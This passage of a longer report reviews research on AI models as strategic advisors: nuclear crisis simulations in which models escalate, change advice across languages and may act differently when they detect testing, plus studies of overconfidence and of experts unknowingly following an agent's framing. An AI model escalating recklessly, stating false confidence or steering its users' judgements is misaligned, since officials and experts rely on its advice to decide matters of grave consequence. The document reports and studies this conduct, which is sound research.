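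These cases are a poor basis for estimating how often AI advice goes wrong. The official who replied to Ornedo said that the US military assesses hundreds of potential threats a day. Suppose, for illustration, that it assesses 300 a day and uses AI for a tenth of them, or about 11,000 a year. If the ship report was the only serious error, the rate was one in 11,000. If only one in a hundred such errors becomes public, there were about 100, and the rate was about one in 110.

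The known cases are also a biased sample. Fake citations are common in it partly because they are easy to prove. An error that no reviewer can recognise will not appear in any list, however much damage it does. Some advice is also hard to classify as right or wrong. The House letter cites reports that Trump spent hours in December 2025 talking to Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, and asked it how Venezuelans would react to the capture of their president, Nicolás Maduro. US forces captured Maduro soon afterwards, but it isn't clear whether Grok's answer influenced the decision.

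For the same reasons, the cases can't show whether AI advisors do worse than human ones. Human analysts also misjudged a Chinese ship's cargo in 1993, and the error over Iraq did far more harm than any known chatbot error. But people have been giving governments bad advice for much longer, and historians remember the worst of it. One of CNN's sources raised a different worry, that AI "allows you to get to a bad idea faster".

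A fair comparison would give similar questions to analysts with and without AI, then count the errors in both sets of reports. The senators asked investigators to look for other serious failures in AI-assisted targeting that nobody had disclosed. Even a complete list would not give an error rate without the number of AI-assisted reports that turned out to be right. Agencies may not have the records to count those accurate reports. The National Archives says agencies should keep AI material they rely on to make decisions, but Wilkinson reports that each agency judges for itself when a chatbot's answer is important enough to count as a federal record.

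## War-game simulations with AI as strategist

The reported cases can't show how often AI models give bad strategic advice, partly because nobody can rerun a real crisis. Researchers have therefore used invented crises, which they can repeat as often as they like. They have let models lead imaginary countries, or asked them what a leader should do, and recorded the models' choices.

### How a crisis simulation works

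Researchers first write a scenario that specifies which country the player leads or advises, what forces each side has and what is at stake. The player then chooses from a fixed list of actions, often ranked by severity from concessions or protests through sanctions and conventional war to nuclear attack. The players may be people or AI models. Some simulations last many turns, with each choice changing the situation, while others consist of a single question. Researchers score the severity of the chosen actions, and sometimes also record who wins and how well each player predicted the other's moves.

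Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, ran one of the most elaborate simulations for *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), published in February. Two models led rival nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. They chose from an escalation ladder of 30 options, which Payne valued from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, though the models saw only verbal descriptions. Each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's next action, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The two actions took effect at the same time, and the side with the more severe one gained territory. Actions at the nuclear levels also had a 5–15% chance of accidentally escalating further than the model had intended.

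### Payne's nuclear tournament

GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games totalling 329 turns. In 95% of the games at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meaning limited strikes on military targets, and in 76% at least one side threatened a strategic strike on cities. *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (King's College London, 2026) reports a milder finding, that both sides hinted at nuclear use in 95% of games.

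The models differed in how far they escalated. The table gives the share of each model's 14 games in which it reached at least the level shown.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of a strategic strike | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column covers three events, and only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. GPT-5.2 twice chose a lower rung, and the accident rule raised its choice to the top rung. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

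GPT-5.2 escalated much further and won more often when a game had a deadline. Without one, the median of its highest escalation levels was 175, which meant moving nuclear weapons forward, and it lost all four games against other models. With a deadline, the median rose to 900, and it won six of eight games. But the deadline games also used different stories. In one, both sides were told that whoever struck first would probably survive and that whoever hesitated faced annihilation. Payne accepts that the design can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story.

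The rules also favoured escalation, since a model that conceded would usually lose territory. The tournament is good evidence that these models will use nuclear weapons in a game where doing so helps them win, but much weaker evidence that they would recommend nuclear weapons in a crisis where restraint would lead to a better outcome.

### The 2024 studies and what came after

Two studies from 2024 shaped this research. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had eight copies of a model run eight countries for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 possible actions. All five models tested escalated at first, sometimes suddenly, and none de-escalated significantly later. Nuclear attacks made up at most about 0.2% of actions for the four models trained on human feedback, but about 7% for a version of GPT-4 without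 that training. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) gave 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, a crisis between the United States and China, and had three OpenAI models simulate teams in the same crisis. GPT-3.5 roughly matched how often the experts chose an action for 16 of the 21 possible actions, GPT-4 for 10 and GPT-4o for 9. Describing the simulated players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change the models' choices.

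Later models bluff, track a rival's reputation and plan over many turns, but it is hard to tell whether they are more aggressive, because researchers changed the games along with the models. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons in the games run by Rivera and colleagues, whereas the newer models in Payne's games used them almost every time, under rules that rewarded it. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026), Solopova, Skorik and colleagues gave six recent models the same crisis exercises as graduate students and found a milder pattern. The models mostly justified their choices by appealing to stability and cooperation, although they, like the students, chose more severe actions in the second round.

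Small changes to the instructions can also greatly affect how much a model escalates. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) reran a simplified version of the 2024 game with one small model. Telling the model to think about de-escalation before acting cut its average escalation score by 57%. Lowering its temperature, a setting that controls how random its output is, cut the score by up to 48%. The paper concludes that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. Results from one small model are not enough to establish that, and the large effect of a simple instruction also means that the advice depends heavily on how an official happens to word the request.

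### Same crisis, different advice

In August 2026 researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, and the company Scale AI released *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). It has 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. In the escalation scenarios, a model advises a real nuclear-armed country and can recommend no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force. Eight models answered every version of every question five times, producing about 380,000 responses.

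The share of answers that recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers recommended threats, and no model recommended nuclear use more than 2% of the time.

More troubling, the models often changed their answers when asked the same question again. All five of a model's answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. On 24% of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The researchers shuffled the order of the options each time, but this had only a small effect, so most of the variation probably came from the randomness with which models generate text. Lowering the temperature would make a model's answers more consistent, but not better.

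An official who asks only once can't see this variation. Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat in one run out of five. If three government offices separately ask it the same question, there is about a 49% chance that at least one will receive that recommendation.

Jensen and colleagues also varied the country being advised and the threat it faced. Models recommended nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and in 10% when advising the United States. These answers may still be consistent, because countries have different forces and doctrines, and models often cited China's pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. Adding sentences that described a threat to the country's survival and mentioned a strategic nuclear strike raised the rate by four to eight percentage points for three of the eight models. A threat to survival is arguably a good reason to change the advice.

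*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models as advisors to an invented country, Alpha, in the last round of a contest over a resource. Alpha has nuclear weapons ready to launch, and its rival has none and can't retaliate. Alpha is losing, level or already certain to win, depending on the version. The prompt states that Alpha's leaders expect to win and doesn't mention civilians or ethics. Touchent put each situation to each model 30 times in each of four languages. The table shows how often some of the models recommended a launch.

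| Model and Alpha's position | English | Japanese | French | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, losing | 97% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, level | 93% | 17% | 90% | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, winning | 40% | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, losing | 90% | 43% | 57% | 57% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1, winning | 53% | 13% | 100% | 100% |

Five other models, including GPT-5.2, showed no such effect, because they recommended a launch in most runs whatever the language.

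A Claude model had translated the prompts, so differences in wording might explain part of the result. Touchent therefore kept the prompt for the winning position in English and told Claude Sonnet which language to reason in. The model recommended a launch in 93% of runs when it reasoned in English and 37% when it reasoned in Japanese. It had recommended a launch in 40% of runs when given the same English prompt without any instruction about language, so telling it to reason in English more than doubled the rate.

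*Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) found that five earlier models also contradicted themselves when they could answer in their own words, far more than differences in phrasing would explain. Multiple-choice questions might still exaggerate such swings by forcing a model to pick one option when it would otherwise qualify its answer.

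### What counts as an error?

The main findings of these experiments are that models tend to escalate, change their advice for irrelevant reasons, and sometimes misread their opponents. The findings don't settle whether each of these is an error, because nobody knows the right answer to most of the scenarios. Lamparth and colleagues designed theirs to have no best action.

Escalation is an error only on some views of strategy. A nuclear threat could be good advice if it prevented a war, though opponents backed down after only 25% of nuclear actions in Payne's games. Scoring advice by who wins doesn't settle whether escalation is an error either. GPT-5.2 lost every open-ended game against another model by holding back, so a score based on victory would count its restraint as a mistake. In Touchent's game, a launch guarantees victory at no risk, but many people would prefer an advisor that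 refused to recommend one. Researchers can instead compare models with human players, but Solopova and colleagues point out that a model can agree with people and still be wrong.

Misreading an opponent seems easier to score, because each prediction can be checked against the opponent's next move. In Payne's tournament, Claude's predictions fell within 50 points of the actual move 66% of the time, GPT-5.2's 59% and Gemini's 51%. GPT-5.2 tended to predict too much restraint, and in 11% of its predictions it underestimated the other side by at least 200 points. Claude made the same type of mistake near the end of a 12-turn game that it was winning. It interpreted GPT-5.2's unfulfilled nuclear threats as a sign of weakening resolve and predicted a demonstration explosion at most. GPT-5.2 instead threatened Claude's cities and won the game.

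A sensible prediction can turn out wrong, so a consistent bias in one direction is better evidence of a fault than a single error. Some strategists would want an advisor to be biased towards expecting the worst, though, because they fear a surprise attack more than a false alarm, while others fear that false alarms start wars.

Changing the advice for irrelevant reasons is an error on any of these views. People who favour threats and people who oppose them can agree that whether a launch is the best choice doesn't depend on whether the question is asked in English or Japanese. If two options are equally good, the advisor should say so. In game theory, the best strategy is sometimes to choose at random to keep a rival guessing, but then the advisor should recommend the random choice openly, with odds that don't depend on the language of the question.

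Inconsistency also gives a minimum error rate without anyone having to know the right answers. Suppose each escalation question in the benchmark has one best answer. On the 57% of questions where the five answers didn't all agree, at least one of the five must have been wrong:

minimum share of wrong answers = 0.57 × 1/5 ≈ 11%

By the same reasoning, at least 5% of the answers were wrong about whether to take nuclear action. The true error rates could be far higher, because a model may give the same wrong answer five times. Gemini was the most consistent model on these questions and also recommended nuclear use most often. Officials can easily detect inconsistency by asking an advisor the same question again, but this won't reveal a systematic error.

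### From the game to real advice

Payne's models made the decisions themselves. The models in the benchmark and the language study gave recommendations, but no official read them or decided whether to act. A military staff might reject a reckless suggestion, or a leader might accept it because it matched their own view. The simulations also supply the facts of the crisis, so they can't test for mistakes like the chatbot's error about the Chinese ship's cargo.

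The crises are fictional too. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, argue that treating games between models as war games is a category error, because war games are meant to study human judgement. This is a good objection to using Payne's results to predict how human leaders would behave. It matters less to a government that wants to know what its AI advisor might recommend, because that government needs to study how models behave.

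Panda and Reddie also suggest why models escalate. Published writing on nuclear strategy covers threats and resolve much more than backing down, and governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons. If models learned from this writing, rival governments could receive advice with the same bias even if they used different models. The wide gap between ERNIE and GLM suggests that other parts of training also matter.

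Models may also behave differently if they recognise that they are being tested. Touchent described the task as an academic game because some models refused to answer direct questions about nuclear strikes. A model might recommend a launch in a game but oppose one in reality. Rivera and colleagues told their models that the actions would have real consequences, but a model could still have guessed that the countries were invented because they were named after colours.

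Few studies include people for comparison. Lamparth and colleagues tested experts but gave them no nuclear options, and Solopova and colleagues tested students. Payne calls the rate of nuclear use remarkably high by historical standards, but no human players faced the same rules and scenarios. Jensen and colleagues recommend giving their questions to experts. This would show whether people are less inclined than the models to threaten nuclear war, and whether experts agree with one another more often than a model's repeated answers match.

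## Measurements of how often models are wrong and how confident they are

Most of the nuclear scenarios have no agreed right answer, so researchers can't use them to measure how often a model is wrong. They can use questions with known answers instead. If they also ask the model how sure it is, they can measure its calibration.

### Two ways to score confidence

Suppose an advisor answers five questions and states its confidence in each answer.

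| Answer | Stated confidence | Result | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | right (1) | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.9 | right (1) | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.9 | wrong (0) | 0.81 |
| 4 | 0.6 | right (1) | 0.16 |
| 5 | 0.6 | wrong (0) | 0.36 |

The Brier score is the average of the last column:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here N is the number of answers, pᵢ is the confidence in answer i, and yᵢ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared differences add up to 1.35, so the score is 0.27. Lower is better and zero is perfect. An advisor that gave every answer a confidence of 0.5, which favors neither right nor wrong, would always score 0.25, so this one did slightly worse.

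The Brier score rewards honesty. If an answer has a chance p of being right and the advisor states q, then on average

expected score = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The second part is zero only when q equals p, so the advisor does best by stating the probability it actually assigns. The first part is small when p is near 0 or 1, so a model can get a good Brier score partly because it has more information, not only because it is well calibrated.

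Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the match between confidence and results. Researchers sort the answers into groups by stated confidence, find the gap in each group between average confidence and the share of right answers, and average the gaps according to the size of the groups:

ECE = Σ (n_b/N) × |average confidence in group b − share right in group b|

In the example, two of the three answers given with 0.9 confidence were right, a gap of 0.233 between confidence and accuracy. One of the two given with 0.6 confidence was right, a gap of 0.1. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the share of answers at each confidence level, which is (3/5 × 0.233) + (2/5 × 0.1) = 0.18.

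A low ECE isn't enough to make confidence useful. If the advisor had given all five answers a confidence of 0.6, its ECE would be zero, since three of the five were right, but the scores wouldn't help its user tell which answers to doubt.

### Eighty-seven open problems

In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, November 2026), ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra listed 100 conjectures in geometric analysis that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling. It gave a probability for each, then worked on them for about three weeks. The researchers removed eight that had been solved before the forecasts and five with faulty wording, which left 87.

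The model solved nine of the 87, with proofs that a computer checked. That is an impressive number of open problems, but its forecasts implied about 54. Its mean stated chance of success was 0.617 and the actual rate was 0.103. The Brier score was 0.351 and the ECE 0.513. A forecaster who said 0.103 for every problem would have done far better:

(9 × 0.897² + 78 × 0.103²) / 87 ≈ 0.093

Nobody knew that rate in advance, of course, but even saying 0.5 every time would have scored 0.25.

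| Stated chance of success | Problems | Solved | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 2 | 5% |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 1 | 5% |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 3 | 18% |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 3 | 38% |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0 | 0% |

The probabilities were still of some use to a mathematician with time for only a few problems, who could start with the ones rated highest. When a solved problem was paired at random with an unsolved one, the model had given the solved one the higher probability about 71% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% by chance. The model solved four of the 17 problems it had rated at 0.75 or above, and five of the other 70.

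But the ranking depends on only nine successes, at least five of which were closely related. It also adds little to the accuracy of the forecasts as probabilities. Replacing every stated probability with the share solved in its row, which is possible only in hindsight, would have given a Brier score of about 0.083, barely better than 0.093.

The way the model chose the problems probably made its overconfidence look worse. Even if it judged difficulty correctly on average, the problems it was most confident about would include many whose difficulty it had underestimated. Khaitan and colleagues list this selection as a limitation, since they have no forecasts below 0.5. But an institution makes the same selection whenever it pursues the proposals its advisor is most confident about.

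The model also made these forecasts before it began the work, and forecasting may be harder than judging a finished answer. On the problem it rated highest, the model reduced the conjecture to a set of inequalities but couldn't prove them.

### Confidence in finished answers

Models do better at judging their answers to short questions. In July 2026, *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Some required precise arithmetic or spatial reasoning. Others asked for an exact word from a well-known book, or for something a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day.

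Each question had four options, so a model that guessed at random and gave a confidence of 0.25 would score 0.1875 on average. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103. The one human tester, who had internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105. Five of the 15 models scored worse than 0.1875, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367.

The paper stresses that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. That comparison is weak because the two models tie to three decimal places. The five models below the guessing baseline are better evidence that a model can be accurate but poorly calibrated, because several of them were reasonably accurate.

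The September 2026 audit *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested work closer to an analyst's. Sánchez gave six models 41 questions about a collection of invented financial documents, which the models had to search with software tools. Each model tried every question three times with only the relevant documents in the folder and three times with irrelevant ones added.

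OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave nearly all its answers a confidence of 90% or more. Its average confidence in those answers was about 98%, but about 82% of them were correct, with or without the irrelevant documents. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated on answers in the same confidence range. With only the relevant documents, its average confidence was 94.5% and 94.8% of those answers were correct. When it also had to search through the irrelevant documents, its average confidence was 93.5% and 88.9% were correct.

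When given only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6 Sol reported at least 90% confidence in all 123 of its answers, including the 21 that the grader marked wrong. A user who checked only the low-confidence answers would therefore not have checked any of those 21.

The audit's automatic grader affected these figures by marking some correct answers wrong because of their form, such as "$8.4M" instead of "$8.4 million". The six models gave 72% of their wrong answers a confidence of 80% or more under the original grading, and about half under a provisional regrading. Sánchez concludes that confident wrong answers remain common under every grading tried, but that their exact share is uncertain.

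The difficulty of the questions helps explain why some studies find good calibration and others find very little. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan et al., 2026) tested 11 older models on six sets of questions. On average the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. Like people, they were overconfident mainly on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones.

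One of the six sets, LifeEval, varied the difficulty while keeping the subject the same. The model was given a person's sex and an age the person had already reached. It then estimated the person's age at death and the probability that this estimate was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The real probability came from US life tables. For the one-year range, the models gave an average probability of 34.2%, while the real figure was 9.6%. Models trained to reason at length before answering were much better calibrated across all of LifeEval, with an average ECE of 0.037 against 0.150 for the others.

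Michael and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that accuracy falls faster than confidence as questions get harder. If so, an average over a mixed set of questions will make an advisor look more reliable than it is on the hard ones, and decisions that could end in catastrophe tend to involve hard questions.

A model's confidence sometimes fails even to rank its right answers above its wrong ones. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, asked six models to match three handwritten exam answers to the ages of their writers. Five were no more confident when right than when wrong, and some were less confident when right. Three texts are far too few to show how common this is.

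### Why training can produce overconfidence

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a huge amount of text. This tends to produce good calibration, because training penalizes a model for giving a 90% chance to words that appear only 60% of the time. Later training can undo this. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reproduces OpenAI's charts showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

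Kalai and colleagues put much of the blame on tests. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that doesn't know someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of a point if it guesses and no chance if it admits ignorance. Of ten popular benchmarks in the paper, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave only partial credit. Developers use such scores to choose between models and training methods, so they tend to favour models that guess.

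OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the paper, shows how large the effect can be by comparing two models on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 thinking mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |

A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

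Reward optimisation, in which training makes high-scoring outputs more common, adds a second pressure. Suppose a model faces many similar questions on which answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B 40%. Training that imitates correct examples leads it to give A a probability of 0.6, which is also an honest statement of confidence. If training instead rewards right answers, and the model picks A with probability q, then

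expected reward = 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q

The reward is highest when q is 1, so the model learns to give A every time, and the probability it assigns to its answer no longer reflects the 40% chance that the answer is wrong. *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) makes this argument for several common training methods, and *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) calls overconfidence a structural consequence of rewarding whole answers as right or wrong.

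Experiments on small models support the argument. Xie and colleagues took a model already trained with reinforcement learning and trained it further on correct examples, which reduced its ECE from 0.163 to 0.034. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) compared several rewards and found the most overconfidence when the reward depended only on correctness. It is less certain how far this explains the behaviour of the leading models, because their developers don't publish the rewards they use. Fable 5's results in the audit suggest that strong models need not be badly overconfident.

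### Rewarding "I don't know"

One remedy is to make wrong answers cost something. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses L points. A model with a chance p of being right can expect p − L(1 − p) points from answering, so it should answer only if

p > L / (1 + L)

If a wrong answer loses 1 point, answering is worthwhile only when the model is more than 50% confident, and a penalty of 9 points raises that threshold to 90%. With a penalty of 1, GPT-5 thinking mini would score −4 per hundred SimpleQA questions and o4-mini −51, which reverses their ranking by accuracy. Kalai and colleagues want tests to state the penalty in the question, so that a model can guess when the penalty is low and abstain when it is high.

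The same scoring also works as a reward in training. *TruthRL* (2025) uses a penalty of 1, and *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) trains separate models with different penalties. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that a moderate reward for "I don't know" could substantially reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, especially in larger models.

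When models decline to answer questions they are unsure about, they usually lose some right answers along with the wrong ones. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, had four leading models answer each SimpleQA question twice and decline if the two answers disagreed. All four gave fewer wrong answers, but also fewer right ones. A model that exactly follows a 90% confidence threshold will decline a question it would get right four times out of five. That is sensible when someone is about to close a control room, but irritating in everyday use.

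Training can instead reward a model for stating its confidence accurately. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, gave a model a point for a right answer and subtracted the squared difference from the Brier score:

reward = y − (q − y)²

Here y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. If a model's stated confidence equals its true chance p of being right, its expected reward is p², so the reward is still highest for the answer most likely to be right. On the question set used for training, a model trained with this reward had an ECE of 0.03, compared with 0.37 for a model rewarded only for right answers. Their accuracy was similar, at 62.1% and 63.0% respectively.

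These methods reduce bluffing, in which a model answers confidently despite some internal sign that it may be wrong. They do much less to reduce mistakes that the model has no sign of. For example, the hypothetical grid model that counted one simulator's results as ten pieces of evidence would have had no internal sign that it should answer "I don't know". The training also requires known correct answers, so developers can't apply it directly to tasks that are hard to supervise.

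### Random and systematic error

Asking a model the same question many times gets rid of some mistakes but not others. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use a standard result from statistics to separate them:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far a model's typical answer is from the truth, and variance is how much its answers scatter from one attempt to the next. Suppose a power line can safely carry 100 megawatts, and an advisor's estimates average 110 with a standard deviation of 20. The average squared error of a single estimate is

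10² + 20² = 500

If the user asks 16 times and averages the estimates, it falls to

10² + 20²/16 = 125

More repetitions will never bring the expected squared error below 100, because the average will still be 10 megawatts too high. Hägele and colleagues found this pattern in a real model, o4-mini, on difficult science questions. As they averaged more answers, up to 32 at a time, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, but the bias did not change.

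Voting behaves similarly and can make things worse. If a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time, a majority of 11 independent attempts is right about 75% of the time, but if it answers correctly only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 25% of the time. The vote also makes the wrong answer look more settled than a single attempt would. Adding models from other laboratories helps to the extent that their biases differ, but the six models in Sánchez's audit tended to fail on the same questions.

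Hägele and colleagues also measured how much of the error in several 2025 models came from variance. That share grew as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Larger models made fewer errors overall, but on the hardest questions a growing share of their remaining errors seemed random. They infer that future failures on complex tasks will look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

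That would be fairly good news for people who take advice, since they can detect random error by asking again. But it may not carry over to the most worrying kinds of advice. The main tests had clear right answers, and Hägele and colleagues thought that the training goals matched what the developers wanted. They warn that where the goals don't match, systematic error could come to dominate as models improve. One such case is training on the approval of reviewers who miss certain faults.

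### The limits of calibration

Calibration is averaged over many answers, so an advisor can be well calibrated overall and still be badly calibrated on a rare type of question. Suppose an advisor answers 10,000 questions, always with 90% confidence, and gets 9,000 right. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. If 100 of the questions concern reactor accidents, it could get 90 of those wrong and its ECE would still be zero, as long as it was right on about 91% of the rest. Scoring the 100 separately would expose the problem, but only if someone thought to do it and knew the answers. Some questions come up only once in a decade, which is too rarely to score them as a group.

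No one can measure calibration or bias where the truth never becomes known. The studies described here therefore use questions whose answers can be checked, such as whether a proof is correct, which a computer can verify, or the chance of dying at a certain age, which life tables give. Strategic advice can seldom be checked this way. Sometimes only one kind of advice gets tested. If a company holds back an AI system because its advisor called it dangerous, the company may never find out whether the advisor was right, and the advisor's record will consist mostly of the systems it approved.

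A model may also become less well calibrated when the type of question changes. The model that Damani and colleagues trained had an expected calibration error of 0.03 on the question set it learned from and an average of 0.21 on six others. The model rewarded only for right answers did much worse, at 0.46, but a user who relied on the 0.03 figure would still have trusted the better model far too much. An overall safety assessment always involves some change like this, because the new AI system differs from those on which the advisor built its record. The advisor may still state 95% confidence, and people can't tell from that number whether it is right as often as before.

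## Experiments on people who receive AI advice

A confident wrong answer does little harm if the reader notices the mistake. Researchers test how often people notice by giving them advice that is sometimes wrong and recording what they decide.

### How the experiments work

In the most informative experiments, people first answer a question alone, then see an AI system's answer and may change their own. The researchers know the right answer, so they can count how often people switch from a right answer to a wrong one. Some researchers plant errors in the advice, and others rely on a real system's own mistakes.

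*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries using a real system's mistakes. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions, then saw the answers of CORA, a system that searches medical texts and cites what it finds. The table groups all 736 decisions by whether the physician's first answer and CORA's answer were correct.

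| Physician's first answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Physician right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |

The advice raised the physicians' overall accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. But in 17 of the 48 cases where a physician was right at first and CORA was wrong, the physician gave up the right answer, which is clear overreliance.

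Nearly all of them involved a citation that seemed to support the wrong answer. Physicians who saw no such support kept their right answer in 23 of 25 cases, while those who saw some kept it in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small, and physicians whom CORA had already persuaded may have judged its citations more generously. Still, it is plausible that citations had this effect, because supported answers were usually right. CORA was correct on 92.9% of the questions where most raters found a supporting citation and on 65.8% of the others.

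### Earlier findings

People followed machines' mistakes long before chatbots. In 2012, Kate Goddard and colleagues reviewed 74 studies of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice. They pooled results from clinical studies and found that wrong advice from decision-support software raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%.

In 2023 Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran an experiment with 758 management consultants, some of whom could use GPT-4. On tasks within the model's abilities, those with GPT-4 worked faster and better. On a task chosen to be just beyond its abilities, they were right 19 percentage points less often than consultants without it.

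*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that measured how experience affects radiologists' accuracy when they receive AI advice. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with the help of what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

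Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones with advice from an AI or a human analyst. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, while those who knew a little relied on it too much. This over-reliance levelled off among those who knew the most.

### Cadets and analysts

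In a later version of the aircraft test, wrong AI advice misled future army officers less often than the public. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier experiment. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify each aircraft, then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The comparison used the easier trials, where the picture showed enough to check the advice. After adjusting for differences such as age, Kahn and colleagues estimated that a wrong AI recommendation led cadets to switch to the wrong answer 8.3% of the time, against 18.2% for the public.

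Kahn and colleagues think the cadets' training may explain the difference. But the cadets were also better at the task. During practice they identified 77% of aircraft correctly, while the public identified 52%, which is close to chance, and people who are guessing have little reason to stick to their first answer. The difference between the groups remained after an adjustment for practice scores, but the public had also taken the test three years before the cadets. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is probably not representative of the average military.

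In October 2026, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin of Anthropic reported an experiment closer to the work behind a policy report or a safety assessment in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*. They asked 50 specialists in causal inference, the study of cause and effect in data, to judge with the help of a Claude agent whether an advisory programme for farms had worked, and to recommend expanding or ending it. The analysts had to make four choices, each between two defensible options, such as which measure of productivity to use. For each choice, a coin toss determined which option the agent would favour. The researchers told the agent to argue honestly and to change its mind if the data clearly pointed the other way.

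The analysts chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), those who had already taken a position gave it up 60% of the time if the agent disagreed. When they explained their choices afterwards, 77% of the analysts repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

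Neither option was wrong, so the experiment doesn't measure how often experts miss an error. The agent's effect on the final recommendation was not statistically significant. But in an exploratory analysis, the four coin tosses alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time.

The agent also improved the analyses. 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. Used like this, an agent may remove the clear mistakes from a report while also making its judgement calls, and the expert's signature would no longer show that anyone had made those calls independently. Different teams could also reach the same answers, since the agent chose the same five options in 91% of runs when it had no instructions to favour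 anything.

### Advice that agrees with the user

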